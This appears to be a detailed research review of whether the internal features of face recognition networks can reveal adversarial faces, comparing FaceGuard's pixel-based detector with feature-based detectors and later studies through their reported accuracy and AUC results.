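# Do Face Recognition Features Carry Information for Detecting Adversarial Faces?

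## How face recognition networks work and how they are attacked

A face recognition (FR) network is a neural network that turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, so that photographs of the same person give more similar lists than photographs of different people. Small deliberate changes to a photograph, often too faint for a person to notice, can make the network fail. Researchers disagree about whether the network's internal activity reveals such changes. Deb, Liu and Jain (2020) concluded in *FaceGuard* that this activity mostly represents identity, while Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2019) used it to build a working detector in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*.

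### From photograph to decision

An FR system first has to find the face. In the FaceGuard experiments, a separate program, MTCNN, located the face and marked five landmarks on it: the two eyes, the nose and the two corners of the mouth. Software then rotated, scaled and shifted the picture until the landmarks were in standard positions. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) report in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* that this alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a widely used FR network, from 98.87% to 99.63%.

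The aligned crop then passes through the network's layers. The network attacked in the FaceGuard tests is ArcFace. In the version described in *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), it takes crops of 112 by 112 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 37,632 numbers. Each layer computes a new set of numbers, called its activations, from the previous set. The final set is the embedding, which has 512 numbers in ArcFace, and the activations of the earlier layers are the intermediate features. The system bases its decision on the embedding alone and normally discards the intermediate features, but anyone who runs the network can record them.

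To compare two faces, the system compares their embeddings $a$ and $b$, most often by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system declares a match.

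Verification is a one-to-one comparison. For example, when a traveller presents a passport, the system compares a new photograph (the query image) with the enrolled one. Identification is a one-to-many comparison, in which the system searches a gallery of enrolled people for the person in the query image.

Any threshold leaves some errors. A false accept matches two different people, and a false reject fails to match two photographs of the same person. Operators commonly choose a false accept rate and use the threshold that produces it. For FaceGuard, Deb and colleagues scored all possible pairs in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public set of 13,233 web photographs of 5,749 people. They set ArcFace's threshold at 0.36, an angle of about 69 degrees, which gave a false accept rate of 0.1%. ArcFace's true accept rate, the share of same-person pairs it accepted, was 99.82%. A false accept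 rate of 0.1% is low for a single comparison, but identification needs a stricter rule because a search through 5,749 strangers would produce about six false matches.

In an example attack from *AdvBiom* (2023), a face with slightly shifted features scores 0.33 against the original, just under the threshold of 0.36, so ArcFace fails to match the two. The same score would count as a match in *AdvFaces* (Deb, Zhang and Jain, 2019), which puts the threshold at 0.28, also for a 0.1% false accept rate on LFW. ArcFace is a training method, and networks trained with it can differ in depth and training data, so a threshold applies only to one trained network and one test set.

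### What training rewards

The embedding gets its useful geometry from the identity loss, the quantity that training drives down. During training an ArcFace network carries one extra layer, which holds a direction in the 512-dimensional space for every person in the training set. Each direction acts roughly as that person's centre. For a photograph of person $y$ the loss is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

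where $\theta_y$ is the angle between the photograph's embedding and the right centre, $\theta_j$ is the angle to the centre of some other person $j$, and $s$ is a scaling constant that Deng and colleagues set to 64. The margin $m$ is a handicap of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. A photograph that lies 40 degrees from its own centre counts as if it lay 69 degrees away, and the loss stays high until every other centre is farther off than that. The cheapest way to lower the loss is to gather each person's photographs tightly around one centre and to spread the centres of different people apart.

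The same geometry holds for people who were not in the training data. On LFW, after removing people who also appeared in the training data, Deng and colleagues found that a photograph lay on average 28 degrees from its person's centre, while the nearest other person's centre lay 67 degrees away. Engineers therefore drop the extra layer after training and keep only the part that produces embeddings. FaceNet reaches a similar geometry with a triplet loss, which pulls a photograph closer to another picture of the same person than to a picture of somebody else.

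The loss has no term for tampering, so as long as the angles are correct, it is the same whether or not the network keeps traces of an attack. Experiments are therefore needed to show how much of a trace survives and in which layers.

### How attacks work

An adversarial face is a photograph altered so that an FR network misidentifies it while a person sees little change. An obfuscation attack lowers the photograph's similarity to the person's own enrolled pictures below the threshold, so that they no longer match. An impersonation attack raises its similarity to somebody else's picture above the threshold, so that the two match. Work on ordinary image classifiers similarly distinguishes untargeted attacks, which succeed if they produce any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which must produce a chosen one. Targeted attacks are usually harder. Using AdvFaces against ArcFace, Deb and colleagues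 succeeded in 64.53% of comparisons for obfuscation and 24.30% for impersonation.

Gradient-based attacks use the network's own mathematics. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that would raise the loss fastest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest such attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

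$$x_{adv}=x+\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $J$ the loss. The attack moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount $\epsilon$. In the targeted version given in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the attacker replaces $y$ with the label they want and subtracts the step to lower the loss for that label.

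Such faint changes do so much damage because their effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a single unit that computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. If every input changes by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by $\epsilon m n$. For a crop of 37,632 values, changing each value by one brightness level in 255 raises the sum by about 148 times the average weight, as much as switching 148 typical values from black to full brightness.

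Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied, each round computes

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

At each step, the attack recomputes the gradient at the current image $x^t$ and changes the image by a small step $\alpha$. If this takes any pixel outside the permitted set $S$ of changes, the projection $\Pi$ brings it back within the set. $S$ usually limits each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Mądry and colleagues started from many random points within these limits to search $S$ more thoroughly. The Basic Iterative Method, one of the attacks that Massoli and colleagues used, repeats the same steps but starts from the original photograph.

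These formulas need a label, but a deployed FR network doesn't output one. Massoli and colleagues addressed this in two ways. They put a 500-person classification layer back on top of the network and attacked that. They also used the deep features attack, which changes the photograph within a pixel limit until its embedding is as close as possible to that of a chosen guide image. An obfuscation attack can instead move the embedding away from that of the original photograph. It must then start from a slightly altered copy, because the distance and its gradient are both zero at the original.

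Two other gradient-based attacks try to keep the change small:

- DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), repeatedly approximates the classifier with straight boundaries and steps to the nearest one until the label changes.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), minimises the size of the change together with a penalty that shrinks as the target label's score overtakes the others.

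A further group, here called learned attacks, alters regions, shape or attributes of the face:

- AdvFaces trains a generator network to output a faint mask, concentrated on areas such as the eyes, nose and mouth, which the attacker adds to the photograph.
- GFLM, by Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces*, shifts and rescales groups of facial landmarks and warps the picture to fit, adding no pixel noise at all.
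- SemanticAdv, by Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), has a generative model edit one visible attribute, such as hair colour, and blends the original with the edited version in whatever proportions fool the network.

In FaceGuard, Deb and colleagues ran six of these attacks against ArcFace on LFW and counted how many genuine pairs still matched. They also measured structural similarity, which equals 1 when two images are identical.

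| Attack | What it changes | Genuine pairs still matched | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.82% | 1.00 |
| FGSM | Every pixel, in one step | 26.23% | 0.83 |
| PGD | Every pixel, in many steps | 4.91% | 0.89 |
| DeepFool | Pixels, by as little as possible | 36.18% | 0.91 |
| AdvFaces | Salient facial regions | 0.17% | 0.89 |
| GFLM | Shape of the face | 68.03% | 0.55 |
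| SemanticAdv | A visible attribute | 70.05% | 0.71 |

ArcFace still matched more than two thirds of the GFLM and SemanticAdv pairs. A test set built from these attacks therefore contains many photographs labelled "adversarial" that ArcFace recognised correctly, and a detector has to flag those as well. The warped faces may look natural despite their low structural similarity, because the index compares the two pictures place by place, so a moved nose lowers the score even on a natural-looking face.

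### Detectors and their scores

A detector is a classifier that labels an input as genuine or adversarial. It typically gives each photograph a score between 0 and 1 and flags the photograph if the score is above a cut-off. The system can then reject a flagged photograph or try to remove the adversarial changes.

Some detectors read pixels. FaceGuard's is a small convolutional network that looks at the photograph itself and never consults the FR network's activations. Others read the FR network's features. The detector of Massoli and colleagues takes the activations at 16 depths of an FR network, measures how far they lie from typical values for each of 500 people, and classifies the resulting 8,000 distances. The network computes its features from the pixels, so they cannot hold more information about an attack than the pixels do. They may hold it in a handier form, or they may have lost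 it on the way. To find out, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the features and see what it can predict. (Biometrics papers also use "probe" for the query image.)

Accuracy is the share of inputs that a detector labels correctly, and it depends on the mix of inputs and on the cut-off score above which an input is labelled adversarial. The FaceGuard comparison used 9,164 genuine and 9,164 adversarial photographs for each attack, with a cut-off of 0.5 for every detector, so a detector that called everything genuine would be 50% accurate. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a cut-off. It is the chance that a random adversarial input gets a higher score than a random genuine one, and guessing gives 0.5. A detector that gave every genuine face 0.1 and every adversarial face 0.4 would have a perfect AUC of 1, but a cut-off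 of 0.5 would label every face genuine, giving 50% accuracy on an equal mix.

A false positive is a genuine photograph that the detector flags. When attacks are rare, most alarms are false positives. FaceGuard's detector flagged 28 of the 9,164 genuine LFW photographs, or 0.3%. According to Deb and colleagues, United States Customs and Border Protection processes over a million travellers a day. At the same rate, the detector would raise about 3,000 false alarms daily.

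A detector's scores also depend on whether the attacks it is tested on were among its training examples (seen attacks) or not (unseen attacks). It can do well on seen attacks and still miss unseen ones.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the FR network. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks the weights, and must either query the system repeatedly or craft the photograph on another network and hope that it also fools the target. Some attacks transfer much better than others. In the tests that Deb and colleagues ran for AdvFaces, PGD obfuscation succeeded in 99.70% of comparisons on FaceNet but 1.49% on one commercial system, while AdvFaces succeeded in 99.67% and 60.71%. AdvFaces is semi-white-box, because it needs a known network to train its generator but not afterwards.

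All these categories concern the FR network. An attacker may know every weight in it and still be unaware that a detector stands beside it. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector too, and can fold it into the attack. If $F$ gives the embedding and $D$ the detector's score, an adaptive obfuscation attack could search for

$$\min_{x'}\ \cos\big(F(x'),F(x)\big)+\lambda D(x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

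The first term makes the match fail, the second keeps the detector from flagging the image, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A detector that uses the recognition network's features is convenient to attack this way, because the gradients for both terms pass through the same network.

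## The view that the features hold identity and little trace of an attack

Deb and colleagues posted *FaceGuard* in November 2020 and revised it in April 2021. The paper presents a defence that uses only pixels and compares this defence with earlier detectors, some of which use the features of an FR network. The feature-based detectors did badly. Deb and colleagues concluded that intermediate features "primarily represent the identity of the input face" and do not seem to contain "highly discriminative information for detecting adversarial faces". Their conclusion still allows for a weak trace of the attack.

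### Why an attack might leave little trace

Training an FR network favours layers that discard whatever does not help tell people apart, such as lighting, expression and faint patterns in the pixels.

A successful attack must still change the embedding, but the change may look like a change of identity. An obfuscation attack succeeds when the altered face's embedding is farther from that of the person's enrolled picture than the matching threshold allows. At the threshold Deb and colleagues used, 99.9% of pairs of strangers are also that far apart. A detector that uses only similarity therefore cannot distinguish an obfuscated face from an ordinary photograph of somebody who never enrolled. This argument is strongest for the embedding and weaker for early layers, which are closer to the pixels.

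Deb and colleagues had another reason to distrust the earlier results. The earlier detectors targeted attacks from object recognition, where a network chooses among a fixed list of labels, whereas an FR network must handle people it has never seen. They said that detectors of adversarial faces had worked only where the set of people was "limited and fixed during training and testing". The detector of Massoli and colleagues, for example, measures a face's distances to the centres of 500 particular people. A genuine photograph of anyone else may lie far from all 500 centres, and so may an obfuscated photograph of one of the 500. A detector that treats unusual distances as a sign of attack could easily confuse the two.

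In *FaceGuard*, Deb and colleagues used t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to plot the ArcFace embeddings of 1,456 LFW photographs of ten people before and after the AdvFaces attack. Each person's photographs still formed a visible cluster after the attack, although some altered faces moved away from their own cluster. Much of the identity information therefore survived even AdvFaces, the attack that fooled ArcFace most often. However, the plot doesn't show intermediate features, and identity could survive alongside a clear trace of the attack.

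### The comparison with earlier detectors

The main evidence comes from comparing the detectors on people none of them had seen in training. Deb and colleagues trained the detectors on CASIA-WebFace, a set of 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people, after removing 84 people who also appear in LFW. For testing, they kept only the LFW people with at least two photographs, 1,680 people in 9,164 photographs, because obfuscation matters only if there is another picture to match. They then used each of the six attacks to make 9,164 adversarial versions.

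They ran the earlier detectors from the original authors' public code and changed only the training data. These detectors trained on examples of all six attacks, while FaceGuard trained on none of them. The table gives the percentage of photographs each detector labelled correctly; guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | AdvFaces | GFLM | SemanticAdv | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
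| SmartBox (hand-crafted features) | 58.79 | 62.53 | 51.32 | 54.87 | 50.97 | 62.14 | 56.77 |
| UAP-D (hand-crafted features) | 61.32 | 74.33 | 56.78 | 51.11 | 65.33 | 76.78 | 64.28 |
| Massoli, MLP version (FR features) | 63.58 | 76.28 | 81.78 | 88.38 | 51.97 | 52.98 | 69.16 |
| Massoli, LSTM version (FR features) | 71.53 | 76.43 | 88.32 | 75.43 | 53.76 | 55.22 | 70.11 |
| Gong, Wang and Ku (pixels) | 98.94 | 97.91 | 95.87 | 92.69 | 99.92 | 99.92 | 97.54 |
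| FaceGuard (pixels) | 99.85 | 99.85 | 99.85 | 99.84 | 99.61 | 99.85 | 99.81 |

The two Massoli versions use the same distances but classify them with different networks. With an average accuracy of 70%, the LSTM version mislabelled about 5,500 of the 18,328 photographs in a test, while FaceGuard mislabelled about 35.

The row for Gong, Wang and Ku is the most useful for judging the claim. Their detector, an ordinary convolutional network trained on the same attacks as the feature-based detectors, was right 97.5% of the time. The attacks had left plenty of evidence in the pixels, but the feature-based detectors did not use it.

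The gap was widest for GFLM and SemanticAdv, the two attacks that most often left the person recognisable to ArcFace. Both Massoli versions scored between 52% and 55% on these attacks, close to guessing, while the pixel classifier made almost no mistakes. If features mostly follow identity, they should change little when the person remains recognisable, so the view predicts these low scores. The Massoli versions did much better on other attacks, reaching 88% on AdvFaces and DeepFool, so the features they used held at least some information about those attacks.

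Deb and colleagues repeated the test on two more face sets, with 19,962 genuine photographs from CelebA and 4,974 from FFHQ. They also included a detector by Goswami and colleagues, which flags a face if its layer responses deviate substantially from average ones. *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes the idea. The next table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy across the six attacks.

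| Detector | LFW | CelebA | FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massoli, MLP version | 69.16 ± 15.29 | 61.78 ± 11.34 | 66.26 ± 10.06 |
| Massoli, LSTM version | 70.11 ± 13.35 | 63.67 ± 16.21 | 69.58 ± 7.91 |
| Goswami and colleagues | 79.37 ± 14.04 | 74.70 ± 13.88 | 80.03 ± 9.24 |
| Gong, Wang and Ku | 97.54 ± 2.82 | 94.38 ± 4.48 | 96.89 ± 2.07 |
| FaceGuard | 99.81 ± 0.10 | 98.73 ± 0.92 | 99.35 ± 0.09 |

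The ranking was the same on all three sets. The best of these feature-based detectors trailed the ordinary pixel classifier by 17 to 20 percentage points.

### How FaceGuard works

Deb and colleagues wanted a detector that would catch attacks it had not been trained on. A classifier they trained to recognise FGSM faces failed on PGD faces. They also tried adversarial training, which trains the FR network on attacked photographs, but it lowered FaceNet's accuracy on genuine LFW faces from 99.13% to 98.27%. Their method, FaceGuard, leaves the FR network unchanged and trains a generator, a detector and a purifier together, starting from genuine photographs only.

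**The generator** produces the training attacks. It takes a photograph $x$ of 160 by 160 pixels and a vector $z$ of 128 random numbers, and outputs a mask $G(x,z)$. Adding the mask to the photograph gives the adversarial face $x_{adv}$. With the weights that Deb and colleagues chose, training lowers a loss of this form:

$$L_G = L_{GAN} + 10\,\cos\big(F(x),F(x_{adv})\big) + \max\big(\epsilon,\|G(x,z)\|_2\big) - \frac{\|G(x,z_1)-G(x,z_2)\|_1}{\|z_1-z_2\|_1}$$

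The terms do different jobs:

- $L_{GAN}$ keeps the face realistic. A separate network, the discriminator, learns to tell altered faces from genuine ones, and the generator's loss falls when its faces pass for genuine.
- The cosine term makes the face adversarial. $F$ is FaceNet, and the loss falls as the altered face becomes less similar to the original.
- The maximum limits the size of the mask. The term stays constant up to $\epsilon = 3$ and grows after that. Spread evenly over the photograph, a mask of size 3 changes each colour value by just under three brightness levels in 255.
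- The last term rewards diversity. It compares the masks that two random vectors produce for the same photograph, and the loss falls as the masks grow more different.

Without the diversity term, the generator could produce the same mask for a given photograph regardless of the random vector. The detector might then learn those few patterns and miss others.

**The detector** has four convolutional layers with 32, 64, 128 and 256 filters, and each halves the width and height of its input. Two fully connected layers turn the result into a score. In every round, the detector trains on 16 genuine photographs and the adversarial versions that the generator has just made of them, so its training examples change as the generator changes.

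**The purifier** has the same architecture as the generator, but it estimates the mask the generator added and subtracts it. It is trained to keep the subtraction small and to produce a face that looks like the original, that FaceNet matches to the original, and that the detector labels genuine. The purifier's masks had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 with the generator's, so it only partly recovered the changes.

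The system sends photographs with low detector scores straight to the FR network and passes those with high scores through the purifier first. Deb and colleagues trained it with FaceNet but tested it with ArcFace. Across the six attacks, it raised the share of genuine pairs that ArcFace matched from 34.27% to 77.46%. NRP, the best rival purifier tested, reached 61.44%. Three versions of ArcFace with adversarial training matched between 11% and 17% of the pairs, fewer than ArcFace with no defence.

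The 28 genuine faces that the detector flagged were often in extreme poses. A flagged face is not necessarily rejected, because it goes to the purifier and can still match afterwards. ArcFace's true accept rate on unaltered pairs fell only from 99.82% to 99.81%. The detector also missed 46 adversarial faces, 44 produced by GFLM and two by AdvFaces. Misses were more common when something like a hat covered part of the face.

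These counts are why the scores in the first table are nearly identical. With 28 false alarms and no misses, accuracy is 18,300 out of 18,328, or 99.85%. The 44 extra errors on GFLM lower accuracy to 99.61%.

### What the ablations add

An ablation removes or changes one part of a system to measure how much that part contributes. Deb and colleagues ran two sets of ablations, one on the source of the training attacks and one on how the detector learns from them.

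| Training of the pixel detector | Accuracy on AdvFaces | Mean over six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| On the six known attacks, without the generator | 91.72% | 97.12% |
| With the generator, without the diversity term | 95.42% | 98.23% |
| With the generator and the diversity term | 99.84% | 99.81% |
| In place of the discriminator | 50.00% | – |
| After the generator had finished training | 52.01% | – |

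Without the generator, FaceGuard's detector was trained on prepared examples of all six attacks, as the feature-based detectors were, and it still averaged 97.12%. The generator and its diversity term therefore account for only 2.7 points of FaceGuard's score and little of its lead over the detectors that used FR features.

The 50.00% result comes from a version that trained the generator against the detector. The generator learned to remove any clue the detector used, so the detector should end up giving every photograph a score of 0.5. In the finished design, the generator trains against only the discriminator, and the detector trains on the generator's output.

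In one version, Deb and colleagues trained the generator first and then trained the detector on the finished generator's faces. The random vector still varied the masks, but the detector was no longer trained on the different masks that the generator had produced earlier in its training. Without them, the detector's accuracy on AdvFaces fell from 99.84% to 52.01%, close to guessing.

This last ablation also shows that a detector may fail because of its training or design, even when its input contains evidence of an attack. The same small network received the same test pixels in both cases, so the evidence was there even when the detector scored 52%. Deb and colleagues inferred their claim about intermediate features from the scores of complete detectors. They report no layer-by-layer probe, which would have tested the features more directly. The Massoli detector, for instance, averages each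 layer's activations over the image and reduces them to 500 distances before classification, so a trace of an attack could be present in the activations but lost in that summary.

### Later restatements and tests

Deb, Liu and Jain soon broadened their criticism of earlier defences in *Unified Detection of Digital and Physical Face Attacks* (2021), which considered 25 types of attack in three categories: adversarial faces, digitally manipulated faces and physical spoofs. They reported that defences with nearly perfect accuracy in one category generalise poorly across all three. In their survey, Kilany and Mahfouz repeat the earlier criticism that detectors of adversarial faces have worked only with a limited and constant number of people, but they give no new experiment to support it. They credit FaceGuard with high accuracy, but warn that defences of its kind depend on modelling varied attacks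 well and can overfit to particular ones.

A more direct test came from Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations*. They attacked ArcFace and compared their own pixel detector with several methods that need access to the FR network:

- LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) examines how closely an image's features sit among those of normal examples. It trained on FGSM faces.
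- The Mahalanobis method measures how far features lie from typical ones, allowing for their normal variation. It trained on no attacks.
- ReAct cuts off unusually large activations before it scores an image. It also trained on no attacks.

Wang and colleagues trained the pixel detector on genuine faces to which they had added artificial noise and patches of colour. Each test used 1,000 genuine and 1,000 adversarial faces. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC across eight gradient-based attacks, then the AUC for two attacks that use generative networks.

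| Detector | Gradient-based, LFW | Gradient-based, CelebA-HQ | Adv-Makeup | AMT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.62–0.78 | 0.53–0.82 | – | – |
| Mahalanobis | 0.87–0.95 | 0.87–0.94 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| ReAct | 0.88–0.92 | 0.87–0.94 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Pixel detector | 0.997–1.00 | 0.92–1.00 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Detection from pixels again worked better than detection from features, as Deb and colleagues would have expected. But the Mahalanobis method reached an AUC of about 0.9 from the features without having seen any attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they carry hardly any trace of one. The attacks were also weak, changing each pixel value by at most 5 levels in 255, and Wang and colleagues report a success rate below 1% at that strength. The method could therefore detect many altered faces that ArcFace would still have recognised.

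Pixel detectors also failed in some of this work's tests. A pixel classifier trained on FGSM faces caught 99.9% of PGD faces, 49.2% of faces made with TIM, another gradient-based attack, and none of the Adv-Makeup faces. The artificial noise and patches solved much of that problem, but the improved detector still failed when Wang and colleagues trained it on LFW and tested it on CelebA-HQ.

Comparing faces with objects gives better support for the view. In *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran LID on ImageNet100, a set of photographs of objects and animals, and it detected PGD with an AUC of 0.975. It reached only 0.71 in the earlier test on LFW, at a similar attack strength. On four other face attacks, including three physical ones that use stickers, glasses or masks, LID scored between 0.51 and 0.70. These results fit Deb and colleagues'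 argument that methods from object recognition often fail on networks that extract face features. However, the two settings differ in more than the type of network, and the face attacks on LFW rarely succeeded.

The strongest counterexample is *LiBRe* (2021), a method that refines an existing network so that its features can be used to detect attacks. It replaces the last block of layers with 20 slightly different copies and measures how much their features differ for the same photograph. Fine-tuning preserves recognition accuracy and trains the copies to produce differing features for photographs with random noise. On face recognition networks trained with three different losses, including ArcFace's, this difference gave an AUC of at least 0.998 against each of nine gradient-based attacks. The ArcFace network's accuracy on LFW went from 99.33% to 99.43%, so its features could be used for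 both recognition and detection.

The features carried a clear trace of both attacks even without the noise training, which teaches the network to react to tampering. A simpler variant trained only for recognition, again with the ArcFace loss, reached an AUC of 1.000 on the Basic Iterative Method and 0.001 on FGSM. An AUC of 0.001 means that almost every FGSM face produced less disagreement than almost every genuine face, so reversing the score would give 0.999. Because the Basic Iterative Method raised disagreement and FGSM lowered it, no single cut-off could catch both.

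One experiment in *LiBRe* supports part of the reasoning behind the FaceGuard claim. On an ImageNet classifier, measuring disagreement in the final label probabilities instead of the features lowered the AUC for detecting FGSM attacks from 1.000 to 0.708. *LiBRe* attributes the drop to the last steps removing information unrelated to the task. If so, attacks would be harder to detect from the final output, but the layers before it would still contain useful evidence.

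The near-perfect results on faces came from tests on fairly strong attacks, which changed pixels by up to 16 levels out of 255. The tests included no learned attacks. When Wang and colleagues ran the method on TIPIM, a gradient-based face attack limited to 4 levels, they got an AUC of 0.53, while their pixel detector reached 0.99.

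## The view that hidden layers of a face network show the attack

Two of the detectors that trailed in the FaceGuard comparison had done much better in their designers' own experiments. *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* introduced one of them, which measures how far each layer's activations lie from their average over genuine faces. Goswami, Agarwal and colleagues (2019) tested it on more attacks in *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Face Recognition*. Massoli and colleagues built the other, which tracks a photograph's position relative to 500 known people from layer to layer. Both groups concluded that intermediate features reveal an attack.

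### Why an attack must change the hidden layers

Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. If an altered photograph produced the same activations as the original at one layer, it would also match the original at every later layer and in the embedding. An attack that changes the embedding must therefore change the activations at every layer before it. Goswami and colleagues start from this argument. They also plotted the activations of VGG-Face, an older FR network, for faces with black lines or a beard-shaped mask drawn over them. Many of the network's filters responded mainly to the added pattern and only weakly to the face.

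The argument proves that an altered photograph differs from its own original, but a detector never has the original for comparison. It has to distinguish the altered photograph from genuine photographs in general, which already differ from one another in person, pose and lighting. If the attack changes the activations less than an ordinary change of lighting does, the difference may be useless for detection. Only experiments can show how large the difference is.

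### Distance from the average face

Goswami and colleagues first ran 40,000 genuine frontal faces from the Multi-PIE data set through the network and averaged the activations at each layer. For layer $i$, with activations $\phi_i(I)$ for image $I$, the average is

$$\mu_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\phi_i(I_j)$$

For a new photograph, they computed the Canberra distance between its activations and this average:

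$$\Psi_i(I)=\sum_{z}\frac{|\phi_i(I)_z-\mu_{i,z}|}{|\phi_i(I)_z|+|\mu_{i,z}|}$$

The sum runs over every activation $z$ in the layer. Suppose a layer had only three activations, with averages of 10, 2 and 0.1, and a photograph gave 12, 2 and 0.5. The distance would be

$$\frac{|12-10|}{12+10}+\frac{|2-2|}{2+2}+\frac{|0.5-0.1|}{0.5+0.1}=0.091+0+0.667=0.758$$

The third activation accounts for almost 90% of the total distance, although it changed by only 0.4 and the first changed by 2. Canberra distance divides each change by the size of the activations being compared, so a small change counts heavily in a unit that is normally near zero. On one of the test sets, Canberra distance gave at least 4.6% better accuracy than Euclidean distance, cosine similarity or the plain sum of differences.

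VGG-Face has 20 intermediate layers, so each photograph yields 20 distances. These are the input to a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups by the widest margin it can find. The SVM was trained on another 10,000 genuine faces and 10,000 distorted ones, all from Multi-PIE. The same procedure on LightCNN, a smaller FR network, gives 13 distances.

This method does not refer to particular people. Goswami and colleagues trained it on one data set and tested it on others with no overlap: 858 photographs of 518 people from MEDS, and 4,688 photographs of 293 people from PaSC, which has lower image quality. So Deb and colleagues' objection that earlier detectors worked only with a fixed set of people does not apply to these results.

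### High accuracy on visible distortions

This detector's best-known scores are for five distortions that anyone would notice. Goswami and colleagues applied each distortion to half of the test photographs, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the percentage of photographs the detector labelled correctly.

| Distortion | VGG-Face, PaSC | VGG-Face, MEDS | LightCNN, PaSC | LightCNN, MEDS |
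|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of thin black lines | 99.9 | 84.4 | 89.7 | 68.4 |
| Noise in the most significant bits | 99.8 | 85.4 | 93.2 | 92.9 |
| Mask over forehead and brows | 99.8 | 84.4 | 81.7 | 92.9 |
| Black band over the eyes | 99.7 | 86.0 | 90.6 | 91.9 |
| Beard-shaped mask | 99.8 | 86.8 | 89.5 | 92.2 |

The grid has between four and ten lines, each one pixel thick. The bit noise changes up to 18% of the pixels, and flipping a pixel's most significant bit changes its brightness by 128 levels out of 255. None of the five distortions uses the network's gradients, but they still lowered LightCNN's accuracy. At a false accept rate of 1%, it accepted 60.1% of genuine pairs on undistorted PaSC images and between 24.4% and 38.1% on distorted ones. A commercial face matcher that did not use deep learning also lost accuracy on PaSC under all five distortions.

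These faces are not adversarial in the sense used for the FaceGuard tests, because a person sees the change immediately. Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) still included both the grid and the bit noise in the hidden test set of the competition described in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, to check whether detectors could handle occlusion and corrupted data as well as gradient-based attacks.

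A single distance from one layer gave most of the detection accuracy. When Goswami and colleagues kept only the most informative of the 20 distances, average accuracy was 95.8% on PaSC and 79.3% on MEDS. It rose to 96.9% and 81.7% with six distances, and to 99.8% and 85.4% with all 20. The researchers do not name the layer, so it is unclear whether the trace was strongest near the pixels or near the embedding.

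They say LightCNN scored lower because it has fewer layers. That explanation fits the results on PaSC but not on MEDS, where LightCNN beat VGG-Face on four of the five distortions.

The FR network's features were much better evidence of an attack than simpler, hand-made measurements of the pixels. Three standard measures of image quality, given to the same kind of classifier, never exceeded 67%, and two descriptors of local texture were at least 25% less accurate than the layer distances. The comparison did not include a convolutional network trained directly on the pixels, the kind of detector that later did very well in FaceGuard's tests.

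A classifier using SSEQ, one of the quality measures, labelled only 16.1% of the PaSC images correctly when the distortion was bit noise. Reversing every decision would have made 83.9% of the labels correct. The relation between quality scores and distortion that the classifier had learned from Multi-PIE was reversed on PaSC. Goswami and colleagues note that the quality-based classifiers mistook poor but undistorted photographs for distorted ones.

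Their own detector had a milder form of the same problem. Its false positives were mostly photographs of very poor quality or with unusually bright or dark lighting. They also give lighting as one reason for the lower scores on MEDS, where it is more extreme. A detector that measures distance from an average face would be expected to make these errors, because a badly lit photograph is also far from the average.

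### Weaker results on nearly invisible attacks

The 2018 paper *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* also tested two attacks that a person can hardly see. One was DeepFool, and the other was a universal perturbation, a single faint pattern that an attacker computes once and adds to any photograph. The paper compared its layer-distance detector with one that smooths the image and one that measures the network's uncertainty when some activations are randomly switched off. The layer-distance detector outperformed both by at least 11% in every case except DeepFool on MEDS, where the lead was just over 3%.

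Those margins need careful reading because the attacks did not always work. Goswami and colleagues computed them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of objects and animals, and then applied them to faces. On PaSC, DeepFool cut the share of genuine pairs that VGG-Face accepted from 54.3% to 28.6%. On MEDS, it did not lower the share, which went from 78.4% to 78.8%. A detector that missed the attacked MEDS photographs would have missed images that the FR network still handled normally. Goswami and colleagues suspected that the higher image quality protected MEDS, and when they shrank its photographs first, the attacks did more damage.

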